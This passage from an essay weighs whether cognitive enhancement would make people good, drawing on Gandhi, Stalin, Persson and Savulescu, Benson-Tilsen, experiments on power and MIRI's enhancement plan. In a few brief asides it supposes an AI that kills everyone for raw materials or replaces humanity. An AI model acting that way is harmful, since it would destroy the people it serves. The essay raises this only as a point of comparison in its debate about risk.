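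Althaus and Baumann also argue that dictators such as Hitler, Mao and Stalin showed strong dark traits and caused some of the worst disasters on record. People like them often want power badly, and they have an advantage in unstable times because they will betray and kill when others hesitate. Dark traits are fairly stable over a lifetime and partly genetic. People with extraordinary intelligence would probably hold a large share of powerful positions. Althaus and Baumann conclude that extremely intelligent sadists and psychopaths would create risks "that outweigh any plausible benefits".

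Althaus and Baumann acknowledge two weaknesses in their historical argument. Historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm and miss it in leaders who did good, and fanatical ideologies have probably mattered more than individual personalities. On the second point, Althaus and Baumann reply that malevolent people are drawn to such ideologies and make them worse, as Stalin arguably did with Marxism. The historical argument shows at least that a few people can do enormous damage. If 10,000 randomly chosen people were enhanced, about 14 of them would start out more than three standard deviations above average on any given dark trait, which is one reason Althaus and Baumann want to screen people for these traits.

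A commenter in an online debate about using genetics to raise children's intelligence thought that sadism and a will to power are part of almost every human mind. Multiplying them, the commenter argued, would be worse than building an AI that kills everyone for raw materials, because extinction would end suffering and an enhanced sadist might prolong it indefinitely. The commenter thought that, to be safe, designers would have to raise every child's empathy by at least five standard deviations and lower sadism by ten, but doubted that parents would accept this, because such saintly children would make them feel like bad people.

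Another participant replied that humans do not seem to become more sadistic as they get smarter and have more options. Clearer Thinking's result on sadism somewhat supports this. But the two participants may be talking about different things, since enhancement could slightly weaken the wish to hurt people while greatly increasing the ability to do it.

The second commenter also asked how bad the worst future would be compared with how good the best one could be. Written as a ratio, where *U* is the value of an outcome:

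R = [U(extinction) − U(worst)] / [U(best) − U(extinction)]

Suppose the worst future is R times as bad as the best is good. If we ignore every outcome in between, enhancement is a better bet than certain extinction only if the best future is more than R times as likely as the worst. For example, if R is 100 and the chance of the worst future is one in 1,000, the chance of the best must be above 10%. The first commenter had called extinction infinitely better than the worst future, which would rule out taking any risk of that future, however small.

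Demanding a ten-standard-deviation cut in sadism goes too far, even for someone who thinks R is large. Most people with a slight cruel streak also have friends, a conscience and a dislike of seeing anyone in agony. The serious danger comes from the few whose cruelty outweighs such feelings, and from ordinary people who gain so much power that nobody can stop them.

### Is Gandhi a safe starting person?

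Enhancing only people whom others admire may not be a sufficient precaution, because their mistakes could survive enhancement. Gandhi easily meets the rough standard of caring about others and refusing to be cruel to them, but he was wrong about some important things. His loyalty to his own values would lead him to refuse a pill that made him want to murder, but it could also have preserved those mistakes.

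As a young lawyer in South Africa, where he mostly lived from 1893 to 1914, Gandhi campaigned for Indians and wrote about Black Africans with contempt. In a speech in Bombay in 1896, he complained that Europeans wanted to degrade Indians to the level of Africans, whom he described as living in "indolence and nakedness". His organisation persuaded the authorities in Durban to give Indians their own entrance to the post office, so that they no longer shared one with Africans. In 1908 he objected to the government placing Indian prisoners with African ones.

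Reflection would very probably have changed these views, because to a large extent it did. By the 1920s Gandhi wrote of the Zulus with respect and rejected the idea that they were barbarians. One cause seems to have been his experience in 1906 leading Indian stretcher-bearers during a Zulu uprising, when he nursed Africans whom colonial troops had flogged. Historians disagree about how far he changed. The biographer Ramachandra Guha thinks he outgrew his prejudice, while Ashwin Desai and Goolam Vahed are much harsher in *The South African Gandhi* (2015).

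The change took many years, and Gandhi was a London-trained barrister throughout, so a lack of intelligence had not held him back. He was also unusually willing to be corrected. He later told readers that if two of his statements conflicted, they should trust the more recent one. Stalin's notes contain nothing comparable about his basic beliefs. If this willingness is the main cause of such changes, it would be a better thing to look for in a candidate than a blameless record.

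His asceticism is harder to judge. In 1906 Gandhi took a vow of celibacy, and he later taught that married couples should have sex only to conceive children. From late 1946, when he was 77, he tested his self-control by sleeping naked beside young women, including his teenage grandniece Manu. Several of his associates protested, and some stopped working for him. In 1944, when his wife Kasturba was dying in detention, he opposed injecting her with the penicillin their son had obtained.

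Better knowledge of medicine might have changed Gandhi's mind about the penicillin. It would have done less if he valued spiritual purity above a longer life. In *Reflections on Gandhi* (1949), George Orwell noted that Gandhi had been willing to let his wife or a child die rather than give them the animal food a doctor had prescribed. Orwell thought this inhuman, though he admired Gandhi in other ways. The nights with Manu involved a different failure. Gandhi treated them as a test of himself, and seems to have thought little about how free a girl who revered him was to refuse. He could have seen this problem without greater intelligence if he had considered her point of view.

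An enhanced Gandhi might have dropped these practices, or he might have found deeper arguments for them and asked more of everyone else. His decency doesn't determine which he would have done. Many ordinary people would not want to live under the values of a saint who thought comfort, medicine and physical love were distractions.

Gandhi's advice on resisting the Nazis had the highest stakes. In November 1938 he urged German Jews to stay in Germany, refuse to submit to discrimination, and accept suffering without fighting back. He recognised that Hitler might respond with a general massacre, but thought that voluntary suffering would bring them strength and joy. Martin Buber, a Jewish philosopher who had left Germany that year, answered that the Nazis' victims died out of sight, where their sacrifice could move nobody. In July 1940 Gandhi appealed to the British to lay down their arms. He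 wrote that they should let Hitler and Mussolini occupy their island, and let themselves be killed if necessary, but refuse to obey.

This advice combined a prediction with a principle. Gandhi predicted that enough willing suffering would soften even the Nazis, which a better judge of evidence should have doubted. He also believed that killing is wrong even when it is the only way to stop a massacre, and no amount of evidence can refute that principle. He still held both views in 1946, when he knew about the death camps. He told the American journalist Louis Fischer that the Jews should have "offered themselves to the butcher's knife", because it would have roused the world and the German people.

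Gandhi's mistake did little damage in 1940 because few people followed his advice. The British government thanked him and kept fighting, and the leaders of his own party declined to rule out armed defence for a free India. A far more persuasive Gandhi might have won them over.

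## Would the outcome be good even if most enhanced people were?

Gandhi's worst advice did little damage because other people could ignore it. Ignoring such advice might not be possible in a society with many greatly enhanced people. Even if nearly all of them were decent, a few cruel ones could do enormous harm, and the decent ones could make mistakes that nobody else could stop.

### Why a few bad people could be enough

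In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that raising people's intelligence without also improving their morals would put humanity at greater risk. Their argument has five steps:

1. Causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress lets ever smaller groups, and eventually single individuals, harm millions of people with nuclear or biological weapons. Cognitive enhancement would speed this up.
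3. In a population of billions, some people will want to do this, even if they are a tiny fraction.
4. Moral enhancement on the scale needed to prevent it is not possible yet and probably won't be for a long time.
5. Until it is, faster scientific progress is in one respect a change for the worse.

In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, a 2011 reply to the British philosopher John Harris, Persson and Savulescu stress that they had called faster progress harmful only "in one respect" and had not claimed that the harm outweighs the good. They later made the stronger suggestion that technological progress has been for the worse overall since people gained the means to end life on Earth, and will be for as long as people cannot be trusted with those means.

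The argument can succeed even if the convergence claim is almost true. If great intelligence made 99.99% of people good, it would still fail to make 100 out of a million enhanced people good.

Harris called the first step "manifestly absurd". Persson and Savulescu defend it by pointing out that most drivers could kill several people on any ordinary day by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save that many. A rescuer can save lives only when something threatens them and the rescuer happens to be able to remove the threat. They also compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes one card. Killing a person takes away all the good in the rest of their life, while rescuing them provides only one of the many things they need to enjoy that good.

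Harris offers vaccination as a counterexample, since a vaccine can go on saving lives indefinitely. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and the World Health Organization needed ten years and the cooperation of every country to wipe it out. Persson and Savulescu answer that someone who released a modified strain in the world's major airports could kill as many people much faster. Harris also points out that a good person could save the world by killing a madman about to destroy it. They reply that this rescue would last only until the next madman or asteroid, while the destruction would be permanent.

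They seem right that people have more opportunities to kill than to save. But the total harm also depends on how many people take those opportunities. Hardly any drivers want to hit a crowd, while millions of people work every day to keep others alive. Average life expectancy worldwide has more than doubled since 1900, despite two world wars and the invention of nuclear weapons. So far, the many people who want to help have more than made up for the few who want to kill. But this record is poor evidence about a catastrophe that could happen only once, because nobody would survive to measure its effect.

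### Can intelligence supply the cure?

The bioethicist Elizabeth Fenton replied to Persson and Savulescu in 2010 that the research they feared was also the best hope of safety. Carter and Gordon quote her dilemma in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*. If scientists continue research into enhancement, a corrupt minority might use the knowledge to destroy everyone, but if they stop, they will never develop the moral enhancement that Persson and Savulescu think humanity needs to survive. Gordon and Ragonese agree in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that holding back cognitive enhancement would threaten progress on moral enhancement too.

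Persson and Savulescu accept most of this. They deny ever wanting to stop cognitive enhancement, and propose directing some of the research it makes possible towards finding biological ways to improve people's morals. So the disagreement is mainly about whether the remedies would arrive before the disasters.

One of their examples shows how hard this is to predict. In 2011 they cited Ebola as a potential weapon with no practical vaccine, because the experimental one had to be given within 30 minutes of exposure. European and American regulators approved a much better vaccine in 2019, as Fenton might have hoped. But that was 43 years after scientists identified the virus in 1976, and an attacker would have no reason to wait for a vaccine.

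Harris (2011), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, goes further than Fenton and argues that moral enhancement must largely consist of cognitive enhancement. His example is racism, which he believes people can defeat through education and argument, without drugs or genetic changes. He also points out that stupid or incompetent people in charge of terrible weapons are dangerous too, however well they mean.

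He has a good case about incompetence. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more than five. Petrov was right, and a less thoughtful officer might have passed the warning up to leaders who had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

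The case about racism is weaker. Persson and Savulescu agree that argument helps, but think that people can realise racism is false and still feel hostile to outsiders. They suspect that this hostility is often hidden behind respectable behaviour until resources run short, and cite the massacres of the 1990s in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia. They also quote Harris's own remark that people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should. If people already know what is right, teaching them more may not help. The studies of ethics professors, who behave about as well as their colleagues, support this reply.

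The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) says that effective moral enhancement depends on moral reasoning and does not replace it. Harris's view would support the convergence claim only if reasoning were enough by itself to make people good, even those who do not want to be.

Carter and Gordon object to dividing enhancement into two separate kinds. They think an enhancement counts as cognitive only if it aims at a flourishing mind, and that a flourishing mind needs more than facts. In one of their examples, Derek memorises sports statistics until he knows more facts than almost anyone, but his relationships suffer and he can't make sensible everyday decisions. He lacks wisdom. Most writers on the subject hold that a wicked person cannot be wise, so aiming at a flourishing mind means aiming partly at goodness.

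Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen emotions such as gratitude and justified anger, but many philosophers think these emotions involve judgements. On Martha Nussbaum's account, anger at someone is itself the judgement that they have wronged you, so improving people's anger would mean improving their judgement.

This is a good reason not to expect a drug that perfects someone's morals without changing their thinking. It is less reassuring about cognitive enhancement. If a pill raised Derek's IQ by 50 points without making him wiser, Carter and Gordon could say that it fell short of the aim of cognitive enhancement, but he would still have the higher IQ. They also call it "obviously implausible" that cognitive enhancement is sufficient for moral enhancement.

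They advise asking what each enhancement would do, rather than sorting enhancements into two kinds. We should ask whether it would make people treat each other better or worse, and in what circumstances. We should also ask whether it would increase the risk that someone builds or uses a destructive technology. These questions are better because they allow for an enhancement that makes most people kinder but also makes the world more dangerous.

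### A worked example

Suppose that one million people receive strong enhancement, and that 1% of them, or 10,000 people, are dangerous beforehand. Enhancement makes half of the dangerous people good, which would be a remarkable success, and makes the other half ten times as capable of doing harm. If each dangerous person would have done one unit of harm without enhancement, the totals are:

- without enhancement: 10,000 × 1 = 10,000 units
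- with enhancement: 5,000 × 10 = 50,000 units

Expected harm rises fivefold from 10,000 units, even though there are half as many dangerous people. New defences would have to stop at least 80% of that harm to bring it back to 10,000 units.

More generally, let *r* be the share of dangerous people whom enhancement reforms, *k* the number of times more capable it makes the rest, and *d* the share of the harm that new defences stop. Expected harm does not rise if

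(1 − r) × k × (1 − d) ≤ 1

The number of people enhanced and the share who start out dangerous make no difference to this condition, because they affect the harm before and after equally. The table shows how much of the harm new defences would have to stop:

| Share reformed | Others twice as capable | Others 10 times as capable | Others 100 times as capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 90% | 99% |
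| 50% | 0% | 80% | 98% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The formula holds only if the people whom enhancement reforms were as dangerous, on average, as those it doesn't. That may be too optimistic. More intelligent people tend to score slightly lower on impulsive psychopathy but are no less manipulative, so enhancement might reform impulsive offenders and leave patient manipulators unchanged.

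But the 990,000 people who were decent from the start also become ten times as capable, and so do the 5,000 who reform. If each decent person does one unit of good before enhancement, the total good rises from 990,000 to 9,950,000 units. Suppose that a dangerous person does *h* times as much harm as a decent person does good. The extra harm is then 40,000 × *h*, so the extra good outweighs it as long as *h* is below 224, even without any new defences. That seems likely for theft, fraud and ordinary violence, so a world with more crime but far more medicine could easily be better than ours.

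Catastrophes are different because the good that other people do cannot make up for them afterwards. Suppose each dangerous person has a one-in-a-million chance every year of causing a disaster that kills everyone. With 10,000 such people, the risk is about 1% a year. If enhancement halves their number to 5,000 but raises each one's chance to one in 100,000, the risk becomes about 4.9% a year. Over 50 years, the chance of extinction rises from 39% to 92%. The real chances are presumably much lower, but the example shows why Persson and Savulescu worry about rare disasters more than about the average person's behaviour.

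Whether new defences could stop 80% of the harm depends on who builds them. Decent enhanced people would outnumber the dangerous ones by 199 to 1, and they could design vaccines, trace plots and guard laboratories. But equal improvement on both sides might not be enough. If police and criminals both became ten times as able, the police might catch the same share of criminals as before, while those they missed did ten times as much damage.

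Persson and Savulescu have also defended a much more drastic protection, an imaginary "God Machine" that would predict people's decisions and prevent those that would lead to atrocities. They argue that it would leave people with extensive freedom. The machine might well stop more than 80% of the harm, but anyone who gained control of it could decide what counted as an atrocity.

### Would it help to enhance everyone?

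Benson-Tilsen is more optimistic about the defenders. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* he argues that if enhancement is widely available, it will strengthen the moral majority more than the people who threaten it. Societies usually rely on large majorities to restrain the few who break their rules. A technology that only a small group can use may help that group escape restraint or tempt it to start breaking rules, but one that everybody can use also helps the majority enforce its rules and perhaps improve them.

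Benson-Tilsen also agrees with Persson and Savulescu that it is easier to harm than to help, but he draws the opposite conclusion. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, how deep, and what to do next. Making a pile of nuclear fuel melt down is easier than getting useful power from it. Since good results take more understanding than bad ones, he expects extra intelligence to help mainly with the good ones. This is especially true of problems that people have to solve on the first try, because they can't learn from failure and have to think everything through in advance.

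Which conclusion is right depends on what currently prevents the harm. Benson-Tilsen's argument works best when people already know how to do something terrible and refrain for other reasons, as is roughly true of crude attacks with cars or knives. More intelligence then adds little danger and may produce a defence. Persson and Savulescu's argument works best when would-be attackers fail because they lack the skill, as many aspiring makers of biological weapons have. A large gain in intelligence could then remove the main protection everyone else has.

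Benson-Tilsen's shortest argument is a reversal test, a method that Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord devised to expose status quo bias. Benson-Tilsen asks whether making people *less* intelligent would lower the risk of extinction, and answers no. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the safest, so he concludes that raising it would probably lower the risk.

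In another online debate about AI, someone asked whether it would be good for the world if one of your friends became ten times as intelligent. One participant thought it would do more harm than good, even if the friend meant well. They argued that people today are not very effective, so their mistakes mostly stay small and cancel out. A far more capable friend who was slightly wrong about how to do good could act on that mistake on a large scale. As evidence, the participant cited dictators who had good aims but did great damage, including Stalin when he collectivised farming.

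The questioner then asked whether it would be better to make the friend ten times *less* intelligent, or to lower everyone's intelligence together. The participant agreed that people would be safer from themselves if they were less clever. Chimpanzees may not have very happy lives, but they run no risk of going extinct because of what one of them wants.

Being less intelligent than humans has not kept chimpanzees safe. They are endangered, largely because humans hunt them and clear their forests. Less intelligent humans would also be worse at stopping pandemics or deflecting an asteroid. But the example of chimpanzees should also worry people who favor enhancement. Most of the people who clear the forests have nothing against chimpanzees, and enhanced people could likewise harm the unenhanced without meaning to.

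The comparison with dictators is imperfect because a dictator gains power without gaining foresight, while the friend would gain both. The participant had noticed this, but doubted that the friend's foresight would grow enough to offset the greater power. That doubt seems likely to be right at least some of the time. A brilliant economist might foresee every effect of a reform on prices but not how millions of people would feel about it.

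The reversal test also doesn't show that large or unequal increases in intelligence would be good. If the present level is too low, a small increase is probably an improvement, but an increase of 50 IQ points could still overshoot the best level. And the test concerns a level everyone shares, while the early years of enhancement would probably make a few people far more intelligent than the rest.

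### Benson-Tilsen's case against himself

Benson-Tilsen answers the reversal test too. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* he collects every reason he can think of why enhancement might make a disaster from AI more likely, even if it were open to all. He points out that laws, customs and institutions have adapted to people as they are now. A sudden change could disrupt them, so the present level might be the safest after all, at least for a while. His other reasons, besides the worry that enhanced people might not become wiser, include these:

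- Dangerous research could speed up more than efforts to control it. The most original research needs difficult ideas, which enhanced people could supply. Controlling it mostly requires time and persuasion, and the voters and officials who have to be persuaded would mostly be unenhanced.
- Building powerful AI could benefit more than making it safe. Many people can work on improving AI at once and see quickly what succeeds. He thinks safety research is harder to divide up, and needs patience and humility as well as a high IQ.
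- Society could lose its ability to restrain enhanced people. Others might not understand what they were doing, notice when they lied, or be able to punish them.
- The people who choose enhancement could be unusually reckless. If the technology is controversial, cautious people will stay away from it. Governments willing to defy international pressure over enhancement might also defy it over AI.
- An early group could stick together. Its members might share the same mistakes, fail to correct each other, and persuade everyone else to trust them.
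- Disputes over enhancement could divide countries and distract them from other dangers. People who missed out might also lose hope of having any say in the future.

Benson-Tilsen does not accept all of these reasons, but several would apply even if every enhanced person were kind. A close group of well-meaning geniuses could all make the same error, and perhaps nobody outside the group could explain what was wrong.

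They also weaken his argument about the moral majority. A majority can restrain only the people it can understand and catch. This might not be a problem if everyone gained the same amount at the same time, but people rarely adopt a technology all at once. The first enhanced people would grow up or work among an unenhanced majority and could hold most of the important positions by the time the others caught up.

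Benson-Tilsen usually answers objections like these by saying that they describe hard problems, which more intelligent people would be better at solving. If society uses intelligence in ways that lead to disaster, people will also need intelligence to find out why and fix it. He may be right, but a society that needs enhanced people to work out how to govern enhanced people will have to trust them before it knows how to govern them.

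### What power does to people

Enhanced people would probably gain a lot of power, and power might change them. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that humans have an evolved tendency to abuse power, which an AI would not have unless someone gave it one. In *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), he calls this tendency "a specific biological adaptation". The evolutionary argument is that an ancestor who used his position to take more wives, and more food for his children, left more descendants than one who shared everything fairly.

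If this is right, a person could gain power with sincere plans to help everyone and find that his plans changed once he had it. Greater intelligence would not remove this tendency unless the treatment happened to alter the parts of the brain responsible. Yudkowsky responds by distrusting his own judgement in such cases. He would not rob a bank for a good cause, even if it seemed justified, because he is human. An enhanced person would still be human, but might be much more confident that he was an exception.

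One reader objected that Yudkowsky's story about prehistoric tribes was plausible but unproven. The objection is fair, and the story is hard to test. Psychologists can directly study the separate question of whether power makes people behave worse today.

The most famous attempt, the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, is close to worthless. Students playing guards became cruel to students playing prisoners, and the psychologist Philip Zimbardo blamed their situation. But recordings and notes that the researcher Thibault Le Texier examined in 2019 show that the organisers had told the guards how to treat the prisoners.

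David Kipnis ran a more careful experiment, published in 1972. Business students managed workers who, unknown to the students, did not exist. Some managers could raise or cut pay, transfer workers and fire them, while others could only persuade. The more powerful managers tried to influence the workers more often, thought less of their work and wanted less social contact with them. They apparently took credit for the workers' output, which made the workers seem less worthy of respect.

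In a 2015 study by Samuel Bendahan, Christian Zehnder and colleagues, leaders decided how much real money they and their followers would receive. Some options raised the leader's pay but reduced the group's total. In the first experiment, with 478 people, leaders who had more followers or more options were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. The second, with 240 people, followed leaders over time. Those who had scored higher on honesty behaved better at the start, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power as the game went on.

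That result matters for any plan to enhance only good people, because a test of character before enhancement might not predict how someone would behave after years of getting their own way. But the players were strangers who played for small sums and would soon go home. Leaders might behave better if they have to live with their followers, or much worse if they can silence them.

Other experiments suggest that power strengthens the tendencies people already have. In 2012 Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reported that power made people more selfish if being moral was not an important part of how they saw themselves, and less selfish if it was. If so, power would widen the gap between Gandhi and Stalin. One of their two studies made students feel powerful by having them write about a time when they had power. This technique has a mixed record. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues found that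 people who had done this exercise were worse at seeing another person's point of view, but *Many Labs 3*, a large replication project published in 2016, found no such effect.

The experiments therefore suggest that power over others often makes people treat them worse, and that being decent does not reliably prevent this. Nobody has tested power on the scale that strong enhancement might bring. Stalin's career only partly fits the laboratory results. Kotkin thinks Stalin grew more paranoid as he gained power, but Lenin was already warning in the winter of 1922–23 that Stalin might misuse the power he had.

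### When the most enhanced person wins

Power would be hardest to limit if people could copy their minds into computers. The essay on uploading that uses Stalin as a counterexample to human goodness also discusses many people uploading themselves. An uploaded person could think faster, make copies and backups, and add new abilities much more easily than someone with a biological brain. The uploads would have ordinary human wishes, including selfish ones, so they would compete with each other and with everyone else.

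In the essay's example, someone reaches an IQ of 1,000, only to find that a person with Stalin's morals has reached 10,000. No IQ test could produce such scores, but the example shows that being brilliant is little protection against someone far more brilliant. An upload who starts improving slightly earlier, or takes more risks with his own mind, might gain a lead that nobody else could close. If so, it would hardly matter that most uploads were decent, because how everyone else lived would depend on the morals of whoever came first.

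A race like this may also favour the wrong people. Someone who worries about value drift will stop after each improvement to check that he still cares about the same things. That caution would make a Gandhi worth trusting, but it could also let a rival who cares only about winning, and skips the checks, get ahead of him.

According to the essay, a virtual tyrant would probably not be content with a virtual palace that took almost nothing from the rest of the world, because dictators also want security, admiration and obedience from real people. They rarely retire, partly because they have made too many enemies to be safe without power. A tyrant in a computer would have the same problem but better tools for dealing with it, since torture, surveillance and control of people's thoughts could all be far more effective there.

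The essay concludes that before the most extreme kind of enhancement, people would need a well-meaning AI at least twice as intelligent as the cleverest upload to enforce the law. This reverses the plan of those who want enhanced humans to make AI safe. But the argument depends on one person being able to outpace everyone else. If improvement is slow, or each advance spreads quickly, several enhanced people or groups could stay roughly level and keep each other in check, as rival countries sometimes do.

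Some people still prefer the risk of human tyrants to the risk of AI. A commenter on *New cause area: human intelligence amplification*, a 2026 post by Benson-Tilsen, thought that superintelligent humans with bad values might be even more dangerous than an AI with bad values, because tribal loyalties and strong emotions drive people. But the commenter also saw a clear advantage in enhanced humans, because they would certainly be conscious, while an AI that replaced humanity might leave a universe in which nobody experienced anything. That is a real advantage if life under the enhanced humans is worth living, but it would be worse for a virtual dictator's prisoners to be conscious, because they could then suffer.

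## Does it matter who is enhanced, by what method and how fast?

The people who most want strong enhancement do not count on it to make everyone good. Several of them recommend picking people for their character, raising their intelligence gradually and watching for changes. If great intelligence made anyone good, nobody would need to choose carefully whom to enhance.

### MIRI's conditions

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligent AI. It hopes smarter humans could then spend years or decades working out how to build it safely. MIRI gives its reasons in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

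MIRI suggests that people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein might learn to notice when they were rationalising, and might even stop expecting clever ideas to work when those ideas would fail. These are hopes about accurate beliefs, and MIRI claims much less about motives. It thinks the smartest people alive have the same basic concern for others as everyone else, and that modestly smarter people would probably keep it because they would have the same kind of brain and the same emotions.

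But if enhancement leaves motives alone, it leaves bad ones alone too. MIRI expects the remaining problems to be manageable under three conditions:

- The people start out visibly altruistic and charitable.
- Their intelligence rises only slowly.
- They work in a well-designed institution with well-designed incentives.

The first condition is a concession that the starting person matters. The other two allow for the possibility that decent people might change as they become more capable, or behave badly in a bad institution. MIRI also accepts that people could reasonably worry about a power grab.

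Someone who believed the convergence claim could still adopt these conditions as a precaution. Even a person who was 95% sure that enhancement would reform a Stalin would do better to enhance a Gandhi, since that is no harder and avoids most of the remaining risk. But anyone who takes this precaution no longer holds that the choice hardly matters.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that such precautions would be enough. In *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025), Millidge points out that humans already have strong drives for power and status, and that power tends to corrupt them. Developers can record much of an AI's reasoning, restore an earlier version and retrain it, but nobody can do these things to a person. If engineers got one AI right, they could also run millions of copies of it, whereas enhanced people would all be different and each could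 go wrong in a different way.

A 2026 reply, *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, argues that similar minds tend to have similar values. People who grow up in today's societies mostly have fairly good values, so slightly modified people in slightly modified societies should have them too. This is plausible for small changes, but by the same reasoning a slightly modified Stalin would have values close to Stalin's, so the argument is a reason to choose carefully who is enhanced.

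One reader of the reply thought it would be fine if 1% of enhanced people were psychopaths, because the others could deal with them, but not if 10% were. The reader added that psychopaths also want to survive, so they have a reason to cooperate on making AI safe. Wanting to survive may give them a reason to cooperate against a shared danger, but it gives them no reason to share power once the danger has passed.

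### What each method leaves intact

The risk of value drift depends a lot on the method. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) compares the main methods. His goal is to create many people seven standard deviations above average in intelligence, a level about one person in a trillion would reach naturally.

His reasons are more useful than his figures. His summary table, which he labels a "table of made-up numbers", has a column for value drift. In the comments below the overview, he explains that the numbers are predictions about complicated things and that he had not thought hard about most of them. He still thought they were better than no numbers, because they gave people something to disagree with.

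| Method | Who becomes more intelligent | What stays the same | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | A new person | Ordinary genes, body and childhood | On sale, with small gains at best |
| Editing an embryo's genes, or those of the cells it comes from | A new person | Body and childhood, if the edits are safe | No reliable way to make many edits |
| Editing adult brain cells | An existing adult | Memories, habits and relationships | Not available |
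| Drugs | An existing adult | Nearly everything | Small gains |
| Brain implants | An existing adult | The original brain, with new connections | Far too few connections |
| Uploading | A copy of an existing person | Only what the scan and the software capture | Not possible |

Benson-Tilsen rates uploading as the method with the highest risk of value drift. The structures beneath the brain's outer layer strongly influence what people want, and they are harder to model than the outer layer because they are more varied. Engineers might therefore produce a copy that was good at solving problems before they had properly reproduced the person's emotions. Where they did not understand part of the brain, they would adjust the software until the copy performed well, and those adjustments would replace some of the effects of the person's childhood.

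An upload could also keep changing itself, with no skull to limit its size. Even a perfect copy of Gandhi might have little in common with him after a hundred upgrades.

The other methods start with a working human brain. Benson-Tilsen thinks this is a major advantage, because the person still has a childhood, a body with ordinary sensations and the usual capacity for empathy. People also cannot reprogram their own neurons by thinking. All this makes an enhanced person more likely to keep ordinary human values, including the bad ones.

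Drugs change people least, but Benson-Tilsen dismisses existing ones as too weak to matter. He estimates that editing adult brain cells would raise intelligence by at most two or three standard deviations, even on optimistic assumptions. Many genes have already had their effect by adulthood, and many cells would not receive the edits.

Implants might achieve more, but he thinks a major effect on problem-solving would probably need over a million connections, and current implants provide fewer than 10,000. Their electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from.

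Benson-Tilsen expects enhancement to succeed by changing the genes that a child starts life with. That makes MIRI's first condition, visible altruism, hard to apply, because nobody can tell whether an embryo will become altruistic. An institution could wait until the enhanced children grew up and hire only the altruistic ones, but the others would be just as intelligent and free to work for someone else.

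Parents might try to select embryos for kindness as well as intelligence. But in the discussion of the reply to Millidge, one participant estimated that people can currently use only about 20% of what determines IQ, and less for other traits. The rest comes from genes whose effects nobody can yet use, from chance, from upbringing and from what people decide to make of themselves. Selection could make cruelty rarer among enhanced children but could not guarantee a particular child would be kind.

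### What is possible in 2026

Nobody can greatly enhance anyone's intelligence in 2026. *HIA and X-risk part 2* notes that companies already screen embryos for parents who want to reduce their children's risk of disease. The same technique can raise expected IQ a little. It relies on a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. The best scores explain about 12% of the variation in IQ, a correlation of about 0.35.

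Suppose a couple has ten embryos and chooses the one with the highest score. On average, the highest of ten values is 1.54 standard deviations above their mean. Embryos from the same parents vary only about 0.71 times as much as people in general. At 15 IQ points to a standard deviation, the expected gain is roughly

1.54 × 0.71 × 0.35 × 15 ≈ 5.7 IQ points

The real gain would probably be smaller, because scores tend to predict differences less well between siblings than between strangers, and not every embryo leads to a birth. But scores have improved a great deal since 2016, when the writer Gwern Branwen estimated in *Embryo selection* that couples could expect to gain less than one point.

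A gain of 50 points would take much more. Benson-Tilsen assumes a correlation of one-third, so a laboratory would have to raise the score itself by ten standard deviations:

10 × 1/3 × 15 = 50 IQ points

No couple has enough embryos for that. Scientists would have to make many precise edits or repeatedly select cells in the laboratory. They would also have to give the resulting cell the right epigenetic state, meaning the chemical marks that control which genes are active. Benson-Tilsen calls this the main bottleneck. Producing such children in large numbers would also require eggs and sperm grown from other cells, which scientists had achieved in mice but not in humans when Millidge wrote in November 2025.

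Millidge expects these techniques to take 15 to 30 years to become widely usable, and the children to take at least another 20 to make important contributions. Benson-Tilsen thinks spending $200 million to $1 billion might produce a working technique within five or ten years, though the children would still have to grow up. On either estimate, MIRI's plan needs a long pause in AI development. MIRI says enhanced researchers probably could not make AI safe under the time pressure of a race.

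### Slow progress and small steps

Genetic enhancement takes a generation, but it could raise intelligence by 50 points in that single step. Implants might arrive later but allow much smaller steps, if surgeons could add a few connections at a time to an adult's brain. Friends who already knew the adult would notice if their character changed.

Suppose someone becomes more intelligent in ten steps, each with a 2% chance of seriously damaging his values. The chance of this happening at least once is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If friends and doctors notice and reverse four out of five such changes, the chance of lasting damage falls to about 4%.

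Small steps can help as much as these invented numbers suggest only if the changes are reversible and other people can recognise them. Nobody can give a grown woman the genes she would have had without enhancement. And after several steps, an enhanced person might be able to deceive the friends and doctors who were supposed to notice the damage.

One proposal is for an uploaded mind to leave an earlier version of itself running, with the power to judge the new version and undo the change. So enhancing uploads, the method with the greatest risk of value drift, might also be the easiest to reverse. But the new version would be more intelligent than the earlier one and might outwit it.

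With genetic methods, people would have to wait about 20 years to learn what kind of adults they had created. Three rounds would take about 60 years if people checked each generation before making a larger change in the next. There is some reason for this caution. In the discussion of Benson-Tilsen's overview, one participant described mice that scientists had engineered to grow extra neurons. The mice had disordered brains and were unusually aggressive and unsociable. Benson-Tilsen aims for seven or perhaps eight standard deviations above average because people have already reached about six, and he thinks a much larger jump could go wrong in similar ways.

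A slow start would also give governments time to write laws and widen access, as the reply to Millidge argues. But growth might not stay slow. Millidge supposes that each enhanced child would eventually cost about $100,000. If investors then spent $1 trillion a year, roughly Millidge's estimate of spending on AI data centres, they could pay for 10 million children a year, about as many as are born in China.

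### Choosing the candidates

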